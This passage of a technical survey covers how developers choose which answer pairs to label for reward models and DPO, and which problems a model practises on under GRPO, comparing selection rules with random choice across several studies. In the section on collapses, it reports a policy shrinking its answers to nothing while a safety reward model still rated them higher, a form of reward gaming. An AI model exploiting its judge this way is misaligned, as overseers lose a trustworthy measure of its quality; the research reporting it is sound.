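The determinant can account for overlap between pairs. Adding the ibuprofen pair to the batch lowers u² for its paraphrase from 1.21 to 0.96 and lowers the paraphrase's score to 0.203. The lithium pair, at 0.230, is then the better second choice, provided that its answers differ in directions unrelated to those of the ibuprofen pair. Finding the best batch exactly would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation that scores every pair once against the whole pool. This is fast, but near-identical pairs still get near-identical scores. Their method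 worked better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, in tests with batches of 125 to 1,000 labels.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, bring the same idea to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. They replace the backbone's list of numbers with a gradient, which records how the score implied by the policy would change with each of its weights. The rule picks the pair with the largest

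√(zᵀV⁻¹z), where z = gradient for answer a − gradient for answer b

and V adds up zzᵀ over the pairs already chosen. V needs no labels, so Lin and colleagues update it after every choice, which steers the rest of the batch towards different pairs.

A full gradient has one entry for each of the model's weights, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small adapter and compress the result, for example to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short answers. They prove that the quantity above limits the error in the estimated score gap for very wide, fully connected networks. They argue that this result carries over to the transformers used as language models.

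### An accurate reward model, a good policy or low regret

Expected information gain and D-optimal design are both meant to make the reward model accurate, but training a good policy doesn't require accurate scores for every answer. Suppose two more answers to the ibuprofen question are gibberish and the committee disagrees strongly about which is worse. A label on that pair would make the reward model more accurate, but to train the policy, the reward model only has to score both answers low.

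Picking the pair with the largest score gap compares answers the reward model rates very good with ones it rates very bad, to check whether the top-rated answers really are good. This rule is almost the opposite of least confidence, but the two can work together. In 2024, William Muldrew and colleagues proposed a two-stage rule that first keeps the questions on which the policy is most uncertain, then picks the pairs with the largest gaps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a rule of this kind against random choice.

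Sometimes the people comparing answers are real users, so poor answers shown during learning affect them. The aim is then to keep regret low, where regret is the total shortfall in quality between the answers shown during learning and the best ones available. In this setting, called a dueling bandit problem, the learner repeatedly shows two options and receives only the user's preference between them.

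Thompson sampling handles the problem by drawing a committee member at random and showing the answer that member scores highest. The version for pairs makes a second random draw to choose the other answer. If both draws give the same answer, there is nothing to compare, so with two candidate answers the chance of a comparison is 2v(1 − v), twice the vote variance. With more candidates, the two rules differ. Thompson sampling shows the gibberish only if some member rates it best, and it stops experimenting on a question once all the members favour the same answer. This protects users, but a mistake shared by the whole committee never comes up for comparison.

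Other bandit rules add a margin for uncertainty to each answer's score and show the answers with the highest totals. This favours answers that might be excellent over those that are reliably mediocre.

### Why choosing questions at random can fail

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that a policy can keep a serious flaw if developers choose questions at random on a limited budget. Their proof constructs a problem with N questions and far fewer labels, T. Two features determine an answer's score, and for illustration they can be reassurance and caution. On all the questions but one, the better answer is simply more reassuring. On the ibuprofen question, it is less reassuring but more cautious:

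- ordinary questions: z = (1, 0)
- the ibuprofen question: z = (−1/2, √3/2)
- true weights: α × (1/2, √3/2)

Here z is the better answer's features minus the worse answer's. The true score gap is α/2 on every question. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which is 18.4 for 10,000 questions, so that labels are almost never wrong. The argument for 100 labels is as follows.

1. Random choice misses the ibuprofen question about 99% of the time.
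2. The labels almost certainly all favour the more reassuring answer.
3. The weights that best fit those labels, among weights no longer than the true ones, are α × (1, 0), which ignore caution altogether.
4. On the ibuprofen question, these weights put the better answer behind by α/2, so the policy gives the cheerful answer and loses 9.2 points.

This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, or 98%. Choosing answers cleverly within each question doesn't help, because nobody ever asks about ibuprofen.

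The result is about the loss on the worst question. Averaged over all 10,000 questions, the loss is less than a thousandth of a point, so the result matters mainly when a rare error is dangerous. The proof also requires far more questions than labels. Das and colleagues point out that with more labels than questions, developers could label every question.

Their remedy, Active Preference Optimization (APO), picks the question and the pair of answers with the largest u. In this example, it reaches the ibuprofen question by its second label, because one label on any ordinary question lowers u more for the other ordinary questions than for the ibuprofen one. Das and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss on the worst question. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many labels halve it. The proof assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the true score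 is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, and that the features and weights stay within set limits. An appendix relaxes the weighted-sum assumption.

The bound also grows with √κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) for any pair under the permitted weights. If score gaps can reach 4, κ is about 57. In the ibuprofen construction, κ is about N², or 100 million, so the bound exceeds any possible loss unless labels far outnumber questions. APO does well on that problem, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

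### A guarantee that depends on the problem

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticises rules based only on the size of the uncertainty. The lithium pair has the largest u, but its score gap is 2.2 with a margin of 1.6, so the plausible values run from 0.6 to 3.8 and all favour the same answer. For the wax pair they run from −0.4 to 0.8, so either answer could be better, even though the margin is much smaller. The paper's simpler rule therefore subtracts the gap from the margin and picks the wax pair.

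Subtracting the gap can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The paper considers d unrelated pairs, all with a score gap of 1 except for one with a small gap ε. Reducing the uncertainty equally everywhere takes about d/ε² labels, because every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs. Subtracting the gap takes about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

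The paper's main algorithm comes with a guarantee for any set of pairs that meets its assumptions. The number of labels depends mainly on

ρ* = the smallest achievable value, over all ways of dividing the labels, of the largest u²/g² among the pairs

Here u is the uncertainty per unit of labelling effort and g is the true gap. Problems need few labels when preferences are clear and many when there are near-ties, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. If no gap exceeds 4, this main term is within a factor of about 7 of the minimum for any equally reliable method, again ignoring logarithms.

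The guarantee assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that the model can represent the true rule, and that there are no exact ties. The last assumption is necessary because the algorithm is designed to order every pair correctly. For two poems with a true gap of 0.01, that could take on the order of 10,000 labels, although choosing the wrong poem would hardly matter. Das and colleagues instead measure the loss from the policy's choice, so choosing the wrong poem counts as a loss of only 0.01. But their measure doesn't show whether the reward model can distinguish a second-best answer from a third-best one, which matters if developers also want to use its scores for ranking.

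The algorithm's confidence formula also holds only for pairs chosen without reference to their labels, so its last step is to collect a new label for every pair it has chosen. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed for that stage. The simpler rule skips this step, but the paper proves the rule's advantage only for the example with unrelated pairs. Both versions assume that z stays fixed for each pair, but developers who retrain the whole reward model after each batch change z, which also changes the uncertainty estimates that guided their earlier choices.

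## Whether choosing uncertain cases beats choosing at random

Real training rarely meets the conditions behind the guarantees for selection rules, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether a rule helps.

In simulated control tasks, choosing the pairs on which a committee disagrees usually beats random choice, though often by a small margin. The results for language models range from large reductions in the feedback needed to no benefit, and some rules for selecting uncertain cases have done worse than random choice.

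### Control tasks and video games

Christiano and colleagues trained a committee of three reward models for each task. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they planned to label and kept the pairs on which the committee's predictions varied most. To test this rule, they repeated the training with pairs chosen at random. The labels came from an oracle, a program that chose the clip with the higher true score, so they contained no mistakes. The oracle gave 700 labels for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

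The rule made performance worse on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called it "a crude approximation" and suggested that a better rule would estimate how useful each label would be. According to *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), the rule helped on around three quarters of the tasks.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) tested committee disagreement on 16 control tasks, using recorded behaviour instead of a live simulator. Its oracle also used the true score. Averaged over three runs per task, committee disagreement beat random choice on 14 tasks. On four of those, the margin was under 1.5 points, on a scale where 100 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward.

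On many of the 16 tasks, a policy trained with a constant reward for every action did about as well as one trained on the true reward, so these tasks are a weak test of any selection rule. The researchers identified five tasks where the reward clearly mattered, and committee disagreement won on four of them. In the smaller of two mazes, for example, it scored 93.5 against 78.2 for random choice.

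A more recent experiment suggests that other design choices can matter more than the selection rule. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated cheetah to satisfy two scripted teachers with different priorities. Picking the most uncertain pairs of clips from a pool ten times larger than needed was consistently but only slightly better than picking at random. Clip length made a bigger difference. With 300 labels per teacher, clips of 50 steps led to better final performance than clips of 35 steps or a single step.

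A scripted teacher judges long clips as quickly as short ones, but people take longer over them. Christiano and colleagues found that judging time rose roughly in line with length for all but the shortest clips, so part of the gain from longer clips would require extra human time.

### Summaries labelled by people

Gleave and Irving tried the committee approach on language. The task was to predict which of two machine-written summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. They hid the labels on about 93,000 comparisons that people had already labelled. At each step, a program drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the one that the selection rule ranked highest, until the reward model had 4,096 labels.

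Gleave and Irving compared random choice with three rules for choosing pairs of summaries: least confidence, Thompson sampling, and the variance of the probabilities predicted by a committee of reward models. Over five runs, none of the three produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. The test may understate how much selection can help, because the rules could only choose among existing pairs. Gleave and Irving point out that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

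In a second experiment, Gleave and Irving checked whether the committee disagreed most on the pairs it got wrong. One human label per pair isn't enough to tell, so they trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained committees on a subset of the pairs, using labels sampled from those probabilities, and measured the error on each pair as the KL divergence of the committee's prediction from the truth.

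The rank correlation between committee disagreement and error was at most 0.36, so the ranking by disagreement accounted for no more than about 13% of the variation in the ranking by error. The correlation rose modestly with more committee members and with larger models. The committee's average predictions were still well calibrated.

### Gains with language models in 2024

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reports that its method for choosing pairs of answers needed far fewer labels than a passive approach to reach high levels of performance. The method chose pairs by double Thompson sampling, used an epistemic neural network to estimate uncertainty, and updated the reward model as the labels came in. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people.

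Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) applied their two-stage rule (uncertain questions first, then large score gaps) to DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. In tests on two datasets with two policies of about a billion weights each, active selection raised the average win rate by 1–6%. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels and also judged the finished policies.

Muldrew and colleagues chose pairs with large score gaps to find those that the policy confidently ranks the wrong way round. A label that confirms a confident prediction changes the model very little, so whether this works depends on how overconfident the policy is. With a score gap of 4, the policy gives its preferred answer a 98% chance of winning. The average label then pushes the scores with a strength of 0.04 if that probability is accurate, but 0.31 if the preferred answer wins 70% of the time. Muldrew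 and colleagues expected such errors to be common early in training, so the benefit should shrink as the policy improves.

### Choosing among one model's own answers

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested a similar two-stage rule on newer models, using policies with 1.7 to 7 billion weights, and found no consistent gain over random choice. Each policy wrote several answers to every question, and pairs of answers were chosen for labeling either by the rule or at random. The policy then trained on those labels by DPO and wrote new answers, repeating this cycle for a total of 625 training steps.

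The oracles were three reward models, ranging from weak to strong, and three sizes of GPT-5. In each experiment, the same oracle supplied the labels and measured the win rate, which is how often it preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's. The researchers also tracked accuracy on seven standard tests to check whether the policy had lost other abilities. These five results, each averaged over three runs, show how widely the outcomes varied.

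| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in test accuracy, random | Change in test accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
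| Instructions, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

On harmlessness, choosing uncertain cases and choosing at random each had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. On following instructions, random choice won six of nine. Across both tasks, random choice won all six comparisons that used a GPT-5 judge. In the third row of the table, the policy trained on uncertain cases had a win rate of only 49% against its starting model, so training had not improved it by that judge's assessment.

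Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle. Saving even one human label at a dollar or more would justify that expense, but active selection saved no labels here.

The strongest argument for active selection is that it may prevent collapses, in which a policy loses its general abilities. Gemma 2B was the most fragile policy on harmlessness. Its test accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another with random selection, but hardly changed with active selection.

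These averages depend on very few runs. The 9.6-point drop has a standard deviation of 15.9, which is about what three runs would give if two stayed level and one lost 28 points. On instruction following, active selection and random choice each had three large average drops. The rule may make some fragile models more stable, but there are too few runs to establish that.

The collapses also show that a high win rate can be misleading. In one run, Gemma 2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing by step 500. The judge, a safety reward model, still scored these empty answers higher than the starting model's more than 70% of the time.

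### Choosing among thirty models' answers

Melikidze and colleagues compared more rules on a much more varied set of answers. For each question, a rule chose two answers from those of 30 language models, which had between half a billion and 671 billion weights. The language model Qwen 3 235B was the oracle. It rated answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average rating won.

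The researchers then trained an 8-billion-weight policy on the labelled pairs by DPO and measured how much its average score on four benchmarks rose from 0.506. Separately, they trained a new reward model on the pairs and measured how much its score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 0.290. The last two columns below give the average ratings of the winning and losing answers.

| Rule | Pair it picks | DPO gain | Reward-model gain | Winner's rating | Loser's rating |
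|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that might be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably good answer and its strongest possible rival | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One answer that might be the best and one that might be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
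| DeltaUCB | The pair that could plausibly have the largest gap | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

For the policy, the rules that selected for uncertainty or low regret gained at most half as much as random choice. The two rules that selected for a large predicted gap in quality gained more than two and a half times as much as random choice. One of the four benchmarks, in which a machine judge compares answers, dominates these averages. The order is the same without it, with gains of 0.036 for random choice, 0.013 to 0.019 for the uncertainty and low-regret rules, and 0.067 and 0.083 for the large-gap rules.

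The ratings help explain this pattern. Double Thompson sampling usually paired excellent answers with each other, so the policy could learn little from the labels. InfoMax mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore hard to predict. Many of its labels identified the better of two mediocre answers.

A large gap can help even without any estimate of uncertainty. Another method in the study always treated a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-weight one's. This method needed no labels and had the largest DPO gain of all, 0.137. The success of the large-gap rules is therefore weak evidence for choosing uncertain cases. Their uncertainty estimates add some variety to the choice, but much of the benefit seems to come from contrasting a good answer with a bad one.

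The results for reward models were different. InfoMax did slightly better than random choice, but the difference of 0.019 is just short of the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. The method that always compared the same two Qwen models did worst by far, with a gain of 0.100. A reward model has to score answers of every kind, so it benefits from varied examples, which random choice already supplies.

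Even the large-gap rules may have no real advantage for training reward models. When the researchers repeated the process with five random seeds, the two rules averaged 0.277 and 0.282 on the reward-model test, about the same as the 0.278 for random choice in the main experiment. The DPO gains fell only slightly, to 0.114 and 0.101. The main results also slightly favour the active rules, because the researchers tuned their settings on the same benchmarks, while random choice had no such settings.

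The benefit for the policy also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, which are related to DPO but use different training losses. With SimPO, random choice gained 0.166 and the two large-gap rules gained 0.175 and 0.181, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. With IPO, only one of the large-gap rules clearly beat random choice. Both rules still reached their best results with far fewer labels, so they would help most when the labeling budget is small.

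### Why the two studies from 2026 disagree

*Random Is Hard to Beat* also picked pairs with large gaps, so its poor results seem to contradict those of Melikidze and colleagues. The main difference is that in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a single policy wrote both answers in each pair. If that policy has learnt to answer the ibuprofen question with a warning and advice to see a pharmacist, both answers will probably contain the warning, and even the largest available gap will be small. With 30 models, at least one is likely to say something badly wrong.

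Melikidze and colleagues tested how much this variety matters by limiting one of their large-gap rules to fewer models.

| Models that wrote the answers | DPO gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

The large-gap rule lost most of its benefit with only the 15 largest models, gaining less than random choice did with all 30. With ten models of very different sizes, it did nearly as well as with the full set. This supports the idea that such a rule needs large gaps to choose from, although the test didn't include random choice within each smaller group.

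The studies also predicted the gaps differently. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used the policy's own probabilities, which may be a poor guide to what the judge prefers. Melikidze and colleagues put 20 small networks on top of a reward model already trained on other preference data. That earlier training probably made the networks' predictions more accurate from the start, so the count of new labels understates the labelling behind the result.

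Muldrew and colleagues found gains with much the same rule. Variety doesn't explain this, since their policies also wrote their own answers. But after each batch, they retrained the policy from its original weights on all the labels collected so far, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* kept training the same policy on new answers. Muldrew and colleagues' older, smaller models may also have made more of the confident mistakes that the rule is designed to catch.

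### Possible reasons for weak gains

One possible reason is that the uncertainty estimates are poor. The best evidence comes from Shin and colleagues, who tested the same rule with two sources of uncertainty. With a committee, choosing the pairs with the most disagreement beat random choice on 14 of 16 tasks. With dropout, the rule beat random choice on only four tasks and did worse on 11. The weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found suggests that committees of language models can have the same problem.

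However, poor estimates can't be the whole explanation. If InfoMax's estimates were pure noise, it would have chosen much the same pairs as random choice and done about equally well. Instead, it chose noticeably different pairs and trained a worse policy. Its estimates seem to have identified answers whose quality was hard to predict, but those weren't the most useful answers for training the policy.

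Another possibility is that uncertain pairs are often ambiguous, so their labels are nearly random. Gleave and Irving suspected this of their summary pairs, whose aleatoric uncertainty (from ambiguity in the pair itself) varied widely and was often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty (from the model's lack of knowledge). Committee disagreement is supposed to separate the two, but it did no better than least confidence, perhaps because the committee's estimates were too weak.

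Ambiguity doesn't explain the failures that Christiano and colleagues reported, because their oracle labelled even the closest pairs correctly. The rule must have chosen pairs that were less useful for some other reason.

Strong pretrained models may also leave little room to improve on random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* argues that such a model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so alignment mainly adjusts its style, and almost any sample of its answers is enough for that. Gleave and Irving instead propose that committee members tend to stay alike when they start from the same pretrained model. Pretraining therefore makes their disagreement a worse guide to error, even though it reduces the number of labels needed.

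The gains on control tasks fit both accounts, since those reward models started from random weights. But control tasks differ from language in many other ways, and none of these studies compared weak and strong pretraining with everything else held constant. Melikidze and colleagues' policy was also pretrained, and under DPO better pairs improved it far more than random pairs did, so at least in that experiment pretraining had left plenty of room for improvement.

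It is also unclear how well the gains would carry over to human labels. Among the language-model experiments here, only Gleave and Irving's comparison of selection rules used human labels, and it found no benefit. In a pilot by Shin and colleagues, six people taught a simulated agent to reach a goal in a maze. Committee disagreement was again the best rule, scoring 122.6 against 134.6 for training on the true reward.

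Machine oracles can also be inconsistent. Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, but GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They used GPT-4 as their oracle. Labels from an oracle as inconsistent as GPT-3.5 would have been of very little use, even for perfectly chosen pairs.

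## Choosing which problems a model practises on

A policy can practise dosage arithmetic against an answer-checking program without new labels, but generating each attempt takes computing time. The policy learns nothing from some attempts, so developers try to choose problems it will learn from, much as they try to choose pairs worth labelling. Both this idea and its main weakness predate language models.

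### Replaying surprising steps

DQN, a network that learnt to play Atari games, kept records of its last million steps, each containing the situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. It drew records at random and trained on each about eight times. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) drew surprising records more often.

The network predicts how much reward will follow each action, and its prediction error for a step is

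δ = reward + γ × (predicted value of the next situation) − (predicted value of the action taken)

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The chance of drawing step i is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, where pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

The small constant ε gives every step some chance of being replayed, and α sets how strongly a step's error affects that chance. When α = 0, all steps are equally likely to be replayed.

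Drawing some steps more often skews what the network learns, because its predictions should be right on average over all the steps. Schaul and colleagues therefore multiply each update by an importance weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored steps, and then divide all the weights by the largest one. Suppose the memory holds four steps with priorities 6, 2, 1 and 1, and α and β are both 1. The first step comes up six times as often as the last, but each of its updates counts for a sixth as much, so on average the correction cancels the priority. The network still benefits from taking many small steps on difficult cases in place of a few big ones. Schaul and colleagues also corrected only partly at first, raising β from 0.4 or 0.5 to 1 over the course of training.

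On 49 games, prioritised replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106%, on a scale where 100% is human performance. On 57 games with a stronger version of DQN, it raised the median from 111% to 128% and made learning about twice as fast.

The method works badly when rewards are random. If an action pays 1 or 0 on a coin flip, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, however often the network replays the step. Errors on predictable steps shrink with practice, so the coin flips take up a growing share of replays. If 1% of stored steps are coin flips and the error on the others has fallen to 0.005, the coin flips get half of all replays when α is 1 and 14% when α is 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues used for this formula. The importance weights reduce the harm to the predictions, but the computation spent on the extra replays is still wasted.

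Schaul and colleagues suggested ranking steps by how fast their error is falling. This did no better in preliminary tests, but they noted that Atari games contain little randomness, so the tests may be weak evidence against the idea. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses estimates of uncertainty to set the priorities.

### Why a group of identical results teaches nothing

The drawback of replaying a language model's old answers is that training has changed the policy since it wrote them. *Prompt replay* (2026) therefore reuses only the problem and has the current policy write new answers.

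Most work on choosing problems uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The policy writes a group of answers to each problem, a program marks them 1 or 0, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight answers to a dosage problem are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.54 and each wrong one −1.62. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

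When the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G attempts get the same mark is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 90% (or 10%) | 66% | 43% | 3% |
| 99% (or 1%) | 96% | 92% | 72% |

Real problem sets contain many problems that a model always or never solves. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a language model with 1.7 billion weights attempt each of 37,970 competition-style maths problems eight times before training. It never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%, so about half would have given no signal. More attempts per problem reduce this share only slowly. During training on randomly chosen problems, the share that gave no signal was 62% with four attempts per problem and still 31% with 32.

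### Why problems solved half the time look best

After excluding problems the model always or never solves, developers still have to choose among those it sometimes solves. They usually score each problem by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that problem. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) derives this score from the size of the training step.

1. A small training step improves the expected reward by roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient.
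2. The gradient is the average, over attempts, of (reward − p) × s, where s is the direction in which the weights must move to make that attempt more likely.
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its squared length is at most the average of (reward − p)² times the average squared length of s.
4. An attempt succeeds with probability p and is then 1 − p above average. It fails with probability 1 − p and is then p below average. The first factor is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

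The score p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a problem, is 0.25 at a 50% success rate, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. *LearnAlign* (2025) explains the score more intuitively, with p as how often the policy sees a right answer to learn from and 1 − p as its room to improve. But the derivation only gives an upper limit on how much the policy can learn from a problem in one step, so it may still learn little from a problem with a high score.

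GRPO complicates the argument because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which, as Foster and colleagues point out, removes p(1 − p) from the limit. Koyluoglu instead adds up the sizes of all the advantages in a group and proves that the total is proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the share of right answers in that group. Problems keep the same ranking, but the total falls more slowly as p̂ moves away from one half. A problem with one right answer in eight has 66% of the total of a problem with four in eight, compared with 44% under p(1 − p).

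Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, reach p(1 − p) by another route. They measure how far the starting policy is from the ideal policy under the drift penalty β, and give p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on the KL divergence between them. However, their exact formula for the divergence,

log(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β

shows that the bound is only an approximation, and only for large β. In practice β is usually small, and the divergence is then close to (1 − p)/β, which is larger for harder problems. At β = 0.01, it is about 88 for a success rate of 10%, 49 for 50% and 10 for 90%. This argument therefore favours hard problems, provided the policy sometimes solves them.

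### Discarding groups that give no signal

The simplest remedy is to have the model answer each problem several times, then discard any group of answers that all received the same mark. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this dynamic sampling. The system keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch of groups with mixed marks. Dynamic sampling was the last of several improvements to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, and it raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems, from 42% to 50%.

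Reports of such gains often count only training steps, which leaves out the discarded answers. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one right and one wrong answer to a problem takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the model's success rate. That is 3 attempts at a success rate of 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Yu and colleagues found that the extra attempts hardly lengthened their training, because a few very long answers largely determine how long each round of generating answers takes. Developers whose hardware is already busy throughout the round have less to gain.

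Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model with stricter filters and averaged its scores on five maths tests. Without a filter, it scored 26.3%. Keeping every mixed group gave 27.3%, and keeping only problems with a success rate between 30% and 70% gave 30.1%. The narrowest range, 40% to 60%, gave 29.9%. With that range, the model passed the unfiltered model's best result in less than half as many training steps, but filling each batch took so many extra attempts that training took longer overall. On a 7-billion-weight model, the 30–70% filter raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

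One-sided filters, which drop only easy problems or only hard ones, all did worse than no filter. Dropping only the problems with no wrong answers lowered the average to 24.2%, which is odd because those problems gave no training signal. Bae and colleagues argue that training needs a balance of successes and failures. Noise could also explain the drop, since a single AIME problem moves the five-test average by 0.7 points.

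Foster and colleagues ranked candidate problems by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate estimated from eight attempts at each problem, and trained on the top quarter. Across five combinations of algorithm and training set, final accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 points, and the model matched the best result from random selection in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. In one of these set-ups, selecting problems lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, so taking 2.5 times fewer steps cut training time by about half.

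The method hardly helped a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, even though many of its problems still had high scores. It also didn't narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. On one set of school maths problems, accuracy approached 95% in training but stayed below 60% on new problems.

### Predicting which problems will be useful

Predicting a problem's success rate beforehand avoids generating answers that are then discarded. Past results on each problem are a poor basis for these predictions, because training rarely returns to the same problem. In Koyluoglu's experiments, the average problem came up at most 0.21 times in a run. Past results also go out of date as the policy improves, and *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found that a selector relying on them increasingly picked problems that no longer gave a signal. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive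 Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses results on one problem to inform predictions for others, and reports speed-ups of up to two times over random selection.

Koyluoglu instead sorts the problems into nine bins, according to how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, his method keeps one estimate of how varied the marks within a group will be, with a margin of uncertainty. Thompson sampling then makes a random draw from each bin's estimate and picks the bin with the highest draw. The margin grows while a bin goes unused, so the method eventually tries it again.

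The table compares methods that train on eight problems per step, with eight answers per problem. Accuracy is measured on 500 held-out problems, where the untrained model scored 37.5%.

| Method | Accuracy | Training groups with no signal | Answers written per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Dropping problems solved 0 or 8 times before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
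| Fixed weights that favour harder solvable problems | 41.6% | 19% | 64 |
| Thompson sampling over nine bins | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| Dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

Each result averages two runs, and a single run varies by about 0.8 points, so the difference between two results also has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The bin method's gain over random choice is therefore fairly convincing, but its lead over the fixed weights is not. Dynamic sampling matched the bin method using about twice as many answers.

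The table shows one of the bin method's best settings. Koyluoglu tested ten ways of dividing a step between problems and answers, in 168 runs, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The bin method beat random choice by 0.64 points on average but did worse in three settings, all with only four problems per step. In the table's setting, doubling the size of the adapter cut the gain from 2.0 points to 0.5.

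Sorting the problems into bins also took 303,760 answers, about 19 times as many as one training run in the table. The sorting can be worthwhile if many runs use the same bins, but it would not be for a single run.

Across the ten settings, the correlation between the reduction in wasted groups and the gain was about zero. Gains were larger when the problems in each step varied more in difficulty, but deliberately increasing this variation helped much less than that pattern suggested. The basic case for these methods, that fewer wasted groups mean better training, is therefore incomplete.

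On programming problems, the same method raised accuracy from 66.1% to 71.9%, compared with 70.6% for random choice. It matched random choice's best score using 63% as many answers. The method had less room to help on a financial research task with partial credit, where only 1.1% of groups had identical marks. In one run per method, it matched random choice's final score on that task using 45% as many answers, but did not improve with further training.

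In *Prompt replay*, a model that returned to problems with a strong signal learnt faster at first, but then levelled off, and a model trained on randomly chosen problems caught up.

### When the hardest problems win

In some experiments, models improved most when trained on problems they solved well under 50% of the time. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models on a tenth of the available problems, choosing the hardest, the easiest, those nearest the median difficulty or a random sample. For a model with 4 billion weights on school maths, the hardest tenth raised accuracy by 34 points, the random sample by 29, the median problems by 27 and the easiest by 3. The hardest problems also worked best for the two larger models.

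The timing of the measurement explains much of this. Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty once, before training. A problem that the model solves 50% of the time at the start soon becomes easy, while a hard one reaches that rate later. With the 4-billion-weight model, 34% of training steps on the hardest problems had mixed results, compared with 25% on the median ones. The selector in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) instead keeps updating its estimates, and a target success rate of 50% did better than 30% or 70% on an arithmetic puzzle.

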